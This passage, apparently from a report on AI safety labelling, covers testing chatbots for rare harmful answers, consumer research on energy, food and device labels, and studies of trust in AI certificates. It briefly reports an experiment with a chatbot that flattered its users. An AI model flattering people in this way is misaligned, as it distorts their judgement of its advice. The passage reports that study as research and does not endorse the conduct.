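The chance that the system runs without failure for another period as long as the test is therefore one half. To give it an even chance of running a billion hours without failure, an observer must already have seen it run that long without failure, which would take about 114,000 years.

The same formula gives a rough answer for the invented chatbot. After 24,000 prompts without a violation, the chance of no violations in the next 10 million is 24,000 divided by 10,024,000, or about 0.24%. Someone who knew only the test result should expect at least one violation on the first day.

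Someone with good reason to trust the software can expect better odds, but Littlewood and Strigini show that those odds then depend mostly on that trust rather than on the test results. They also consider a developer's record. If *n* previous products all met a standard, and the observer started with no opinion about the developer, the chance that the next one meets it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After four successful models, the fifth has about an 83% chance, and even that assumes it resembles the earlier ones in the ways that matter.

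Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less, because the common ones turn up first. In one data set that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average time to the next failure less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault. If a developer patches its chatbot to handle the three prompts it failed and reruns the same test, the assessor can't treat the clean result as zero violations in a fresh sample.

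Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion at NASA. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Observing a single failure would take about 1.14 million years on average when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies. They allowed one theoretical exception, for a system that rarely receives an input in use but testers can run very quickly.

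Chatbots come closer to that exception than aircraft do, because a laboratory can run thousands of copies at once. To show that a service with 10 million conversations a day averages less than one violation daily, an assessor would need about 30 million conversations without a violation. That is three days of traffic, which a large developer could simulate. It would be harder to make the conversations representative of real use and to find a judge accurate enough to assess them. The product would also have to stay the same throughout the test, or the assessor would be combining results from different systems.

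### Forecasting failures that the test did not find

A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, uses that information to predict failures in a larger set of prompts. For each test prompt, the researchers estimate the probability *p* that the model gives a harmful answer and convert it into a score, −log(−log *p*). Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a roughly straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate the score of the riskiest prompt in a much larger set.

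They tested this on prompts asking how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, the share was 72% for the riskiest prompt, and about a third of those forecasts were too low.

An error of a factor of ten is too large for awarding a grade, because a forecast of 0.1% could mean a true rate of 0.01% or 1%. The forecast is still accurate enough to warn a developer, before any user encounters the failure, that a model with clean test results probably has a problem. Jones and colleagues assume that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, so the method doesn't cover new kinds of use or attackers who adapt.

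Estimating the tiny chance of a harmful answer for every prompt normally takes thousands of answers. Angell and colleagues need fewer because they sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, made by altering its internal calculations. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If half the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and each of those is a thousand times less likely under the original model, the original's estimated chance of a harmful answer is 0.05%.

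This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling, and could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. The tests covered only single questions to small models that don't reason before answering. The method requires access to the model's weights, so an assessor with an ordinary account can't use it, but a scheme owner could ask the developer to run it and let the assessor check the work.

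### A floor beside the average

Two chatbots with the same average failure rate can differ in how predictably they fail. Suppose an assessor tests both on 500 scenarios, each in four wordings, and asks each wording four times. Each chatbot gives 80 harmful answers out of 8,000, so both are 99% safe on average. The first chatbot's harmful answers all come from five scenarios, so it behaved safely every time in 99% of scenarios. The second's come from 80 different scenarios, so for it that figure is 84%. The first has five faults that its developer can look for and a school can warn teachers about, while the second might fail in almost any scenario.

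Google researchers measured a similar gap with easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam* (24 November 2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people can answer, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four closely related questions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four questions in a family correctly across repeated attempts, those five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

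The difference was much larger for some other models. In a comparison of 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all scored at least 98.5% when one success in several attempts was enough. When the researchers required consistent success, the scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. A label that gave only the best-of-several score would make these models look almost identical.

The test covers elementary skills, not harmful behaviour, and 86% isn't an estimate of how reliable the models are in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts, so the exam is harder than a random sample of easy questions. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a homework chatbot that handles only text might do better.

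This design is still a good one for a safety label to copy. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the researchers calculate their error bars by resampling whole families of related questions, so that four related questions aren't treated as independent. They also keep 432 of the prompts private so that developers can't train on them.

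A scheme owner could publish the average share of safe answers beside the share of scenarios in which every answer was safe. The second figure depends on the number of answers sampled per scenario. If each answer independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, 96% of scenarios are entirely safe after four answers, 85% after 16 and 37% after 100. The label should therefore state that number beside the second figure, and buyers can compare two products on this figure only if the number is the same for both.

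## How shoppers read energy, nutrition and security labels

A scheme owner can print an honest figure and still mislead a school that misinterprets it. AI labels are too new for there to be much evidence of how buyers read them, but researchers have studied labels on refrigerators, food and internet-connected devices in some detail. Some used sales records, and others ran choice experiments, in which people say which of several hypothetical products they would buy.

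### Smaller effects in shops than in experiments

Laboratory studies and supermarket trials of labels can give very different answers. Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases*, tested four nutrition labels in 60 supermarkets, putting 1.9 million labels on 1,266 foods and analysing 1,668,301 purchases. On average, the effects were 17 times smaller than in comparable laboratory studies.

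The most effective design was Nutri-Score, a five-step scale from a green A to a red E. It raised purchases of the healthiest third of foods in each category by 14% but did not affect purchases of the rest. INSEAD Knowledge's *What's Up Front?* points out that real shoppers are also checking prices, planning meals and dealing with their phones and children. People in a laboratory have little to look at except the label.

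The factor of 17 is an average for four food labels, so it can't be used to forecast sales from a survey about an AI label. But it is a good reason to doubt the size of any effect measured only through hypothetical choices.

### Buyers who use the mark instead of the figures

US law requires refrigerators to carry a yellow EnergyGuide label, which gives the yearly electricity use and an estimated running cost. Manufacturers can add the Energy Star mark to models that are efficient enough. *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information* (Houde, 2018) analysed sales at a large US retailer between 2008 and 2011. Many models lost the Energy Star mark in that period, most of them when the government tightened the requirement in 2008, so Houde could compare sales of the same refrigerator with and without the mark.

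Houde had no direct record of what buyers looked at and inferred it from sales. Buyers who use running costs should respond to every dollar of difference between models, while buyers who use the mark should respond only to whether a model has it. The table gives the estimated share of each kind of buyer in three income groups, each with at least 45,000 observations.

| | Income under $50,000 | $50,000 to $100,000 | $100,000 or more |
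|---|---|---|---|
| Use running costs | 34% | 50% | 56% |
| Use the Energy Star mark | 21% | 10% | 17% |
| Ignore energy use | 45% | 41% | 27% |
| Value that mark users place on the mark itself | $163 | $422 | $430 |

The last row shows how much shoppers who use the mark would pay for it beyond the value of the energy saved. For a $1,300 refrigerator, this is between an eighth and a third of the price. These shoppers may enjoy helping the environment, or they may think the mark means a better refrigerator in general. Houde can't separate the two explanations.

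Using a simpler model that treated all buyers alike, Houde estimated that the mark was worth only $30 to $57. Earlier research on hypothetical purchases had put its value at $250 to $349, which is in line with Houde's figures for mark users but several times too high for buyers as a whole. Perhaps an experiment makes everybody look at the mark, which most people in a shop don't use.

Houde then simulated the same market without the mark, keeping products and prices fixed. Buyers were better off by $4.70 to $11.80 per refrigerator, depending on their income. Most of this gain depends on treating the extra value that people place on the mark as a mistake, which is debatable if they are paying to help the environment. When Houde removed that extra value, the mark still cost buyers $0.60 to $2.90 on average, because some of them would otherwise have taken running costs into account. These losses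 are tiny, but they are a warning for anyone who plans to put a seal beside a table of test results, because the seal can draw readers away from the better information in the table.

Newell and Siikamäki (2013) found a similar effect in a randomised experiment, reported in *Nudging Energy Efficiency Behavior*. They assigned 1,217 US homeowners to one of 12 label designs and asked each to make six choices between water heaters. When the design included the Energy Star logo, people favoured the models that had it but became less sensitive to differences in running cost.

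The running cost in dollars was still the most useful information on the label. People who saw little besides that cost would pay about $0.80 more upfront to save $1 in future running costs, after adjusting for how much each person preferred money now to money later. With the full EnergyGuide label, they would pay $1.04, which is close to breaking even. Adding the Energy Star logo raised this to $1.50, and a European-style letter grade had a similar effect. *Can Product Labels Nudge Energy Efficient Behavior*, a summary of the revised study in Resources, reports that people overvalued the savings by about 35% with either the logo or the letter grade.

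Whether those buyers spent too much depends on how future savings are valued. Most participants discounted the future heavily. If economists instead apply a 5% yearly discount rate to everyone, the logo and the letter grade roughly break even, and the EnergyGuide label on its own leads people to spend too little on efficiency. The logo and the grade clearly push people towards efficient models, but the strength of that push isn't tied to what the efficiency is worth.

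### Figures that readers take at face value

Buyers may use the detailed figure without understanding it. The running cost on an EnergyGuide label assumes national average prices and use, but a medium-sized room air conditioner costs about $28 a year to run in Washington state and $316 in Florida. Davis and Metcalf (2014), in *Does Better Information Lead to Better Choices?*, asked 2,440 people to make three hypothetical choices between air conditioners. Half saw the national figures and half saw figures for their own state.

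The state figures reduced the average lifetime cost of the chosen air conditioner, including its purchase price, by $10.12. In the states with the highest running costs, the saving was about $23. People didn't choose much more efficient models overall, but those in places where efficiency would pay off bought more of the efficient ones.

Few participants knew whether their label had used national or state electricity prices. Immediately after choosing, more than half were unsure, and only 17% of those who had seen state prices answered correctly. The national label includes a line saying that costs will depend on local rates and use, but people who saw it showed no sign of adjusting their choices for either. Only a fifth of participants knew how their state's electricity prices compared with the national average.

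This makes Houde's estimate that 34% to 56% of buyers use local running costs look rather high. People spending $1,300 on a refrigerator have more reason to check those costs than people answering a survey. But Houde inferred what buyers knew from sales, whereas Davis and Metcalf asked people directly.

A chatbot's failure rate is also an average over particular conditions. A purchasing officer for a school district whose pupils mostly write in Spanish may apply a figure from English tests to them, even if the label includes a caveat that results vary by language. A separate figure for Spanish would probably help more than the caveat.

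Putting the details behind a link is unlikely to solve the problem. Caven, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the Use and Usefulness of Four IoT Security Labels*, showed 500 US adults security labels for light bulbs, cameras and thermostats. Two of the four designs had working QR codes that led to more information. Each participant saw 24 codes, about 12,000 in total, and the pages behind them received 42 visits. A real buyer might be more curious than someone taking an online survey, but a scheme owner shouldn't count on readers finding an important limitation through a link.

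### Seals, grades and detailed panels

Caven and colleagues also tested how well each label helped people find the most secure of four products.

| Label | Chose the most secure product | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| A single mark for products that meet a minimum standard | 21% | 22 seconds |
| Five levels named bronze, silver, gold, platinum and diamond | 46% | 20 seconds |
| A panel listing security and privacy practices | 52% | 48 seconds |
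| A rating out of five locks | 88% | 19 seconds |

The single mark was the US Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary label that the Federal Communications Commission announced in July 2023. People did no better with it than chance, which was 25%. A pass/fail mark can't rank the products that pass, however it is drawn, so it can only help people choose between a certified product and an uncertified one.

Two of the labels had five levels, but people did almost twice as well with the locks as with the metals. Readers have to know that diamond is above platinum and platinum above gold to use the metals, whereas they can see from the locks how far a product is from the top. Caven and colleagues designed the lock label, so an independent test would be welcome, but the explanation is sensible. It also suggests a problem for AILuminate's grades, because a buyer who sees "Good" beside a chatbot's name can't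 tell that two grades are higher.

Food research also favours scales. *Nutrition Info and Other Front-of-Package Labels and Simulated Food and Beverage Purchases*, a randomised trial with 5,636 US adults, compared several designs in simulated shopping. Labels that rated foods from least to most healthy led to healthier purchases than either the nutrition panel proposed by the US Food and Drug Administration or labels that gave only positive information. Nutri-Score was also the most effective label in real supermarkets, so the evidence for scales includes real purchases.

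For some time, though, many buyers will compare a labelled AI product with an unlabelled one. Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice*, studied this kind of choice with 2,918 UK adults. Each participant saw one of seven labels and made 20 hypothetical choices among connected devices, some with the label and some without. The middle column of the table gives the factor by which the label multiplied the odds of choosing a device, averaged over four types of device. A factor of 1 means no effect.

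| Label | Effect on the odds | Average estimate of the chance that the device could be hacked |
|---|---|---|
| Grade A | 3.6 | 43% |
| Grade D | 2.2 | 58% |
| Grade G, the lowest | 0.8 | 63% |
| Seal of approval | 3.1 | 44% |
| Panel with good features | 5.2 | 51% |
| The same panel with a security icon | 5.5 | 49% |
| Panel with poor features | 2.1 | 55% |

The last row is the most surprising. People who saw that panel read that the device would receive security updates for only a short time and would share their personal information with third parties, yet the panel still doubled the odds that they would choose the device. Some may reasonably have preferred a known weakness to an unknown one, and others may have taken any label as a good sign. Either way, a disclosure panel with mediocre test results could help sell a chatbot, especially if its competitors publish nothing.

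Only the lowest grade, G, failed to attract buyers, and its negative effect was statistically clear only for security cameras. Caven and colleagues report from earlier research that people prefer an unlabelled product to one with a bad grade. If so, the maker of a G-rated product will leave a voluntary label off. Buyers will then see mostly good grades and won't be able to tell badly rated products from untested ones.

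The panels did better than the seal and the grades in this experiment, whereas the panel in Caven and colleagues' study was slow to use, and people were much less accurate with it than with the locks. The tasks were different. Johnson and colleagues measured whether a label made a device more attractive, and a panel can do that without helping people identify the safest device. Their panels were also short, with three main facts.

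### Warnings that contradict what buyers believe

In 2016 Chile began to require warning labels on packaged foods that exceed set limits for sugar, calories, salt or saturated fat. Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, used purchase records from 524,000 regular Walmart customers to study the effect on breakfast cereals. They also asked 1,500 people in Argentina, which didn't have the labels, to estimate each cereal's sugar and calorie content.

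Demand for cereals that people had wrongly believed to be low in sugar and calories fell by 40% relative to unlabelled cereals, and the fall lasted. The fall was small and temporary for cereals that people already knew to be sugary or high in calories. Argentinian shoppers' beliefs may differ somewhat from those of Chilean shoppers, but other evidence fits this pattern. *Identifying Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Behavior* (2020) found that Chile's warnings reduced purchases of cereals but had no effect on purchases of chocolates or cookies, which few people believe are healthy.

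Nutri-Score, by contrast, did not reduce purchases of unhealthy foods in the supermarket trial. This doesn't show that warnings work better than bad grades, because the countries, foods and rules were different. The Chilean results do suggest that a warning is worth printing when it corrects a mistaken belief. Telling parents that a chatbot sometimes makes mistakes probably won't change many decisions, but telling them that it stops discouraging self-harm in long conversations could, if they had assumed it would continue to.

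A label's rules also have to match what readers think the label means. Chile's law exempts foods without added sugar, salt or saturated fat, so plain oats carry no calorie warning even though they exceed the limit. A shopper who takes the missing warning to mean "low in calories" would be wrong. Similarly, a chatbot may have no warning about medical advice because it gives good advice, or because the scheme doesn't cover medical advice.

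### Rescaling a grade

Grades lose their meaning when products improve and the scale stays the same. The European Union's energy label originally ran from A to G. As more appliances reached the top, the EU added A+, A++ and A+++, until an A could be one of the worst grades in the shop. In March 2021 it began returning to a plain A-to-G scale, with stricter thresholds that left room at the top for better products. Under these thresholds, a refrigerator could drop from A+++ to C without using any more electricity.

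Research on how people read letter grades helps explain why the plus signs were a problem. Houde cites a study in which consumers said they would pay more for an A on the European label than the energy savings were worth. Another study, of Swiss cars rated from A to G, found that only those with an A sold at a premium. If many buyers look for an A and largely ignore the other grades, a scale with three grades above A will mislead them.

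Pass/fail marks need the same maintenance. In 2008, about half of the refrigerator models on the US market (1,278 of 2,524) lost their Energy Star status. Sales data suggest that buyers valued a refrigerator less once it had lost the mark. Rescaling therefore costs producers money, which gives them reason to resist it.

AILuminate grades chatbots relative to a reference system, so its grades get stricter as that system improves. This avoids a build-up of plus signs, but a buyer who compares an old Good with a new Fair may choose the worse chatbot. When the EU rescaled its energy labels, people could at least tell old labels from new ones by the plus signs at the top of the old scale.

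### Trust that spreads to untested qualities

The halo effect is the tendency to let one favourable quality improve one's opinion of the rest. A shopper who reads "low fat" on a cereal bar may assume the bar is also low in sugar. Reviewing earlier research, Johnson and colleagues link seals of approval to this effect and to the assumption that a labelled product must be better than an unlabelled one.

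A halo effect would explain why some of the refrigerator buyers Houde studied valued the Energy Star mark so highly. The mark concerns only energy use, but a buyer who took it as a sign of good workmanship might well pay $400 extra for it. However, Houde couldn't rule out environmental motives, which weakens the evidence for a halo effect.

Experiments on connected devices offer more direct evidence. Johnson and colleagues asked people how strongly they agreed, on a seven-point scale, that products with their label would protect them from online threats such as hacking. Agreement averaged 4.4 among people shown the panel with good features and 5.0 among those shown the same panel with a security icon. With more than 400 people in each group, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Participants had also read a short description of their label, which may account for some of the increase,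 but both panels gave the same facts about updates and data sharing.

More detail on a label doesn't necessarily reduce the halo effect. Caven and colleagues asked people whether the product they had chosen provided various security features, without telling them what it had to do to earn its label. People who could see more information tended to be more willing to trust in qualities that weren't on the label. A panel with a chatbot's scores for hate speech, self-harm and sexual content might therefore convince a parent that somebody had also checked its medical advice. Many readers would also struggle with the vocabulary. Only 34% of the study's participants could pick the correct definition of brute-force protection, which stops attackers from guessing passwords through huge numbers of attempts.

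Johnson and colleagues are more optimistic, concluding that their labels did not create a false sense of security because people gave even an A-rated device a 43% chance of being vulnerable to hacking. This shows that few people thought the label made a device immune, but not that they trusted it the right amount, because nobody knows the true figure for these invented devices. Asking about hacking also reminds people that it is possible, which a label in a shop may not do.

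### How producers respond

Labels can help people who never read them, because producers change their products. Many Chilean cereal makers altered their recipes to get just below the labelling limits. Average sugar concentration fell 11.5% and calorie concentration fell 2.8%, while the prices of unlabelled cereals rose 5.5% relative to those of labelled ones.

Barahona and colleagues used a model of the cereal market to estimate how much producers' responses to the labels mattered. With recipes and prices fixed, the labels made consumers better off by the equivalent of 1.1% of their spending on cereal. Compared with that, the gain was 7% smaller when producers could adjust prices and 70% larger when they could also change recipes.

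This affects where a scheme owner should set the limit. A limit stricter than the one that tells shoppers the most about the cereals on the shelf can do more good, because it gives producers more reason to change their recipes. In the model, the best limit cut sugar intake by a further 38% and increased the gain to consumers by 20%, compared with the most informative one. A strict limit works only if producers can meet it at a reasonable cost. *Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and colleagues, 2025), a later study of many kinds of food, found that Chileans' sugar intake fell by 9% and their calorie intake by 6%, but that the crowding of products just below the limits varied widely between categories. This is probably because some recipes are harder to change than others.

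Refrigerator makers also design models that only just qualify for Energy Star. The mark is less useful to buyers because producers have already arranged their products and prices around it. Houde found that people who relied on the mark would have done about as well by ignoring energy use altogether, even without counting the extra money they paid for the mark. The designers of an AI scheme with a single threshold should expect products to cluster just above it too, and buyers will then learn little from the seal about how certified products differ.

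### Where the comparison with AI weakens

The large gains from Chile's reformulated cereals are a poor guide to what an AI threshold would achieve. Two laboratories can test different boxes of a cereal and get nearly the same figure for sugar, which is also what the shopper wants to avoid. If a producer cuts the sugar from 25 to 22 grams per 100 grams to escape a warning, everyone who eats the same amount of the cereal as before gets less sugar. A chatbot developer who brings the violation rate on a test just below a threshold helps pupils only if the improvement carries over to conversations outside the test.

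Energy use is also fairly easy to measure. Houde chose refrigerators partly because their electricity use depends little on their owners' habits. The cost of running an air conditioner depends more on local conditions, but Davis and Metcalf could still calculate it for each state from electricity prices and hours of use. Nobody has a comparable formula for predicting a chatbot's failure rate in a particular school from its failure rate in a test.

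Running costs also gave the energy researchers a standard for judging how shoppers responded to labels. Newell and Siikamäki knew how many dollars efficiency would save, so they could say that people overvalued it. A researcher who finds that an AI label makes parents 20% more willing to let a child use a chatbot has no such standard for saying whether 20% is too much. Mistakes with AI are also harder for buyers to discover. An inefficient air conditioner raises the electricity bill, but a parent may never see the conversation in which a chatbot gave harmful advice.

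Connected devices have more in common with AI than food or appliances do. Attackers look for their weaknesses, software updates change them after the sale, and their labels often list indirect signs of security, such as how long the manufacturer will provide updates. But the studies by Johnson and colleagues and by Caven and colleagues both used hypothetical tasks, a method that badly exaggerated the effects of food labels. Before relying on a survey, the owner of an AI labelling scheme could run a field trial by adding the label to a random half of the certified products in an online catalogue for schools and comparing how often schools buy the labelled and unlabelled products.

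## How users and procurers read certificates on AI systems

Researchers have also tested marks on AI products, mostly by showing people a certificate and asking how much they trust the product. The results conflict. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) found that a label raised trust in AI and willingness to use it, while *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer et al., 2024) found that seals generally did not affect trust.

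### Why the experiments disagree

Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 Swiss adults. Each survey participant picked one low-stakes use of AI, such as recommending music, and one high-stakes use, such as medical diagnosis, and rated their trust in both from 0 to 100. They then read about the Digital Trust Label, an existing Swiss certification mark, and rated the same two uses again, knowing that the AI had earned the label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones.

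This design makes an effect easy to find. The label was the only new information between the two ratings, so participants could easily guess that the researchers expected a higher second rating. No group rated the AI twice without a label, so the survey can't show how much of the rise came from asking again.

That can't be the whole explanation, because *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) compared separate groups and still found an effect. In its first study, 128 people read about an AI system that screens job applications. Those who also saw a certification label rated the system's competence and reliability about one point higher on a seven-point scale.

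Differences in who issued the label may explain more of the conflict. Wischnewski and colleagues found that trust in an AI system did rise among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. In their third study, de Almeida and colleagues told participants that a foundation specialising in AI had awarded the label after a panel of experts checked the product. This gave participants a good reason to trust the label, which they would not have with a seal from an unknown body. When Scharowski and colleagues asked who should award an AI label, 49% of answers named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and 5% a company.

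*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of automated investment advice, reviews two other possible explanations. Participants in an older study that found no effect may not have known or understood the label. Other researchers propose a tipping point in trust, above which a label adds nothing. The Swiss survey fits this idea, since gains were larger for high-stakes uses, which people trusted less to begin with. But de Almeida and colleagues found that their label worked about equally well for high-stakes and low-stakes uses.

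The measured effect of a label also depends heavily on who takes part in the study. The second study by de Almeida and colleagues recruited 232 people through social media and direct messages, and the third recruited 846 people to match the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity. The same detailed label raised ratings of competence and reliability by 2.6 points in the second study and 0.8 in the third. The third study's comparison group read that the AI had not received a label, which should, if anything, have made the effect larger. A scheme owner who tests a new label on students and friends of the staff could overestimate its effect threefold.

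### Trust in things nobody checked

The Digital Trust Label has 35 criteria under four headings: security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. The reliability criteria include keeping the service running. The label gives no figure for how often an AI system's decisions are correct. Yet 71% of participants in Scharowski and colleagues' study said they would be more likely to accept an AI's decision if the AI had a label, and willingness to use AI in hiring rose from 36 to 64. An auditor could confirm that a recruitment tool encrypts applicants' data and rarely goes offline, even if the tool ranks applicants badly.

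Some interviewees warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". Interviewees also had trouble with the headings. Eleven of the 12 suggested that the security criteria covered what they had in mind, but only two said this of "fair user interaction".

People seem to want somebody to check the system itself. Of the seals that Wischnewski and colleagues studied, participants understood verification seals the least, even though they most wanted verification. A scheme owner could therefore mislead buyers, because few who see the word "verified" will know whether the assessor tested the AI's answers or read the company's paperwork.

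A grade can change people's opinions of a product even if it isn't based on any assessment. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 German-speaking adults fictional smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a red, yellow or green label. Participants read that the colour showed how well a product met seven European criteria for trustworthy AI. They weren't told what each colour required, and Pfeuffer had assigned the colours at random. Trust, intention to use and the price people would pay all rose from red to green. This is good evidence for using several levels, since people understood the order immediately, but each participant saw all three colours, which made the differences hard to miss.

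In Pfeuffer's study, participants who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly followed the colours more closely, trusting green products more and red ones less. Knowing about AI therefore doesn't seem to protect people from an empty grade, though knowing about certification might. OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*, a consultancy's summary of interviews with 15 AI experts and 15 lay users, reports that the experts were more sceptical and based their trust on how robust the certification process was, whereas Pfeuffer's participants had no process to examine.

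In Thinks Strategy and Insight's *Public attitudes towards AI assurance*, most participants from the UK public would trust a product knowing only that it was certified. Interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) worried that technical measurements on an AI label would overwhelm or bore ordinary users. But text that is easy to read can raise trust without informing readers. De Almeida and colleagues tested a detailed label that named seven principles of trustworthy AI but gave no results for any of them, and people still rated the system's competence about half a point higher than with a plain label.

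### Products without a certificate

In Pfeuffer's experiment, people rated products without a label about the same as products with a yellow one. They apparently assumed that a product they knew nothing about was average.

The third study by de Almeida and colleagues was less favourable to uncertified products. Each participant rated two AI systems. In one group, only the first system had a label, and in the other, neither did. The table gives average ratings on a seven-point scale.

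| | Group shown one certified system | Group shown none |
|---|---|---|
| Competence and reliability of the first system | 5.06 | 4.27 |
| Competence and reliability of the second system | 3.92 | 4.21 |
| Intention to use the first system | 4.04 | 3.40 |
| Intention to use the second system | 3.03 | 3.32 |

Both groups rated the same second system, but people rated it about 0.3 points lower when the other system had a certificate. This drop is less than half the certified system's gain. Its cause is uncertain because the researchers randomised the order, so half the participants rated the second system before the first. All of them had read that some AI systems earn a certificate and that this one had not.

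That last detail probably explains the difference from Pfeuffer's result. People assume a product is the best, or at least average, when it has no label and nobody mentions it, but they mark it down when they read that it has no certificate. A tender form with a "Certified: yes/no" column therefore leads buyers to mark down every small supplier that can't afford an audit. A hospital that wants to compare products fairly could replace the column with a question about what evidence each supplier has.

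### From trusting a system to relying on it

People can change their opinion of an AI system without changing how they use it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people and a chatbot that flattered its users. A label that only disclosed that the chatbot was an AI made no detectable difference. Labels that warned about the flattery or its effects lowered trust, perceived objectivity and willingness to return, but by less than a fifth of a standard deviation. They had little effect on how far people followed the chatbot's advice and none on how well understood people felt.

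Certificates may also lose their influence once people have used a product. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises an experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before they started, those who believed it was certified trusted it about 11% more and were about 5% less vigilant. Afterwards, trust and vigilance depended mainly on how reliable the system had been. An unreliable system disappointed people more if it was certified, and this disappointment lowered their trust.

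The same experiment found one benefit, which was that people followed correct advice more often when the system was certified, especially if it was otherwise unreliable. But using advice well also requires rejecting wrong advice, and lower vigilance could make that harder.

Outside the laboratory, users may not discover from experience that a certificate is misleading, because they often never learn of the system's mistakes. For example, a nurse may send a patient to the waiting room on a triage assistant's suggestion and finish the shift before the patient gets worse.

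*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did with a partly informative mark. In the experiment, 330 people made 30 decisions each, such as whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, they could rely on their own judgement or hand it to one of ten AI systems. Three, six or nine of the ten were bad, depending on the group. Some groups saw each system's accuracy score. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones, which had done well in testing despite poor training data.

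Erlei and colleagues assumed that a good system would be right 90% of the time, a bad one 15% and an unaided person 55%. The table, calculated from those figures, shows how often a person would be right after choosing an AI system at random, with and without the scores.

| Bad systems out of ten | Any system | A system with a high score | Share of high scorers that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 7 in 8 |
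| 6 | 45% | 65% | 4 in 6 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 1 in 4 |

The same test is used in every row, but the meaning of a score depends on how many systems are bad. If six are bad, the score makes an AI system a better choice than a person's own judgement, but if nine are bad, even a high-scoring system is usually a bad choice. A low score shows in every row that a system is bad, because only bad systems get one.

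Participants used the scores sensibly, handing over about as many decisions as people without scores but choosing better systems. This improvement offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, but it shrank when nine in ten systems were bad. Another group facing nine bad systems also saw the quality of each system's training data, so they could identify the good one with certainty. They still gave it only about 58% of their decisions, which cost them roughly a fifth of what they could have earned.

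A certificate is strong evidence that an AI product is good only if bad products seldom get one, and it is weaker evidence in a market full of bad products. Buyers don't know how common bad products are or how often they pass. A scheme owner could help by publishing how many products applied and how many failed. If all 60 applicants passed, the certificate may do little to help buyers tell good products from bad ones.

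### Professional buyers

None of these experiments tested people who buy software for an organisation, so they are weak evidence about AI procurement. A purchasing officer can demand the report behind a certificate, question the supplier and write the answers into a contract, none of which a survey participant could do. But the officer rarely uses the product and may never hear about its mistakes. An officer short of time could also check only that a certificate exists, much as the public uses it as a shortcut.

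Many organisations already ask technology suppliers for security certificates. ISO/IEC 27001 is the security counterpart of the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 and covers how an organisation manages information security within a stated scope. SOC 2 is an accountant's report on a service provider's controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls as of a given date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period and lists the exceptions the auditor found. Cyber Essentials is a UK government-backed scheme that covers five basic technical protections, such as firewalls and prompt security updates. The government requires it for some of its contracts.

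These documents can help a hospital judge whether a supplier is likely to lose patients' data, but not whether a triage assistant recognises a heart attack. A buyer who accepts one as evidence that the assistant gives safe advice makes the same mistake as the survey participants who trusted an AI's decisions because of a digital trust label. The SOC 2 format is still worth copying for AI because the buyer receives a report that includes the failures.

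Evidence about the AI itself is harder for a buyer to get. The Responsible AI Institute's *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps* calls for further work to make certification possible beyond an organisation's management system. Some product marks now exist, such as UL 3115 and AIUC-1, but a buyer may struggle to find an independent assessor to check a particular product. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, worth about £1.01 billion in 2024, but describes independent third-party firms as a relatively small part of it.

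Hospitals in the United States have also had information from their health-record software. A federal rule adopted in 2023 required certified software to give users a standard set of facts, often called a model card, about the predictive tools supplied with it. The government later proposed dropping the requirement. Unlike a seal, a model card can describe the patients whose data trained a tool and the uses its developer advises against. But the developer writes the card, and Erlei and colleagues note that model cards vary widely in how informative and usable they are.

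A scheme owner who expects hospitals to rely on a mark should test it on hospital purchasing officers. The owner could show 200 of them the same product offer, with a certificate that covers an older version than the one on sale. Half would see only the certificate, and the other half would also see a one-page statement of its scope. Comparing the share of each group that notices the mismatch would show whether the statement helps, and a low share in both would show that the mark needs redesigning.

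### A hospital and a certified triage assistant

Suppose a hospital is considering an AI assistant that asks patients about their symptoms and suggests how soon a clinician should see them. The supplier advertises it as "Certified safe for triage". The purchasing officer should first ask for the certificate, the statement of its scope and the assessor's report. If the supplier won't provide them, or if the certificate covers only the supplier's management processes, the hospital should treat the assistant as uncertified.

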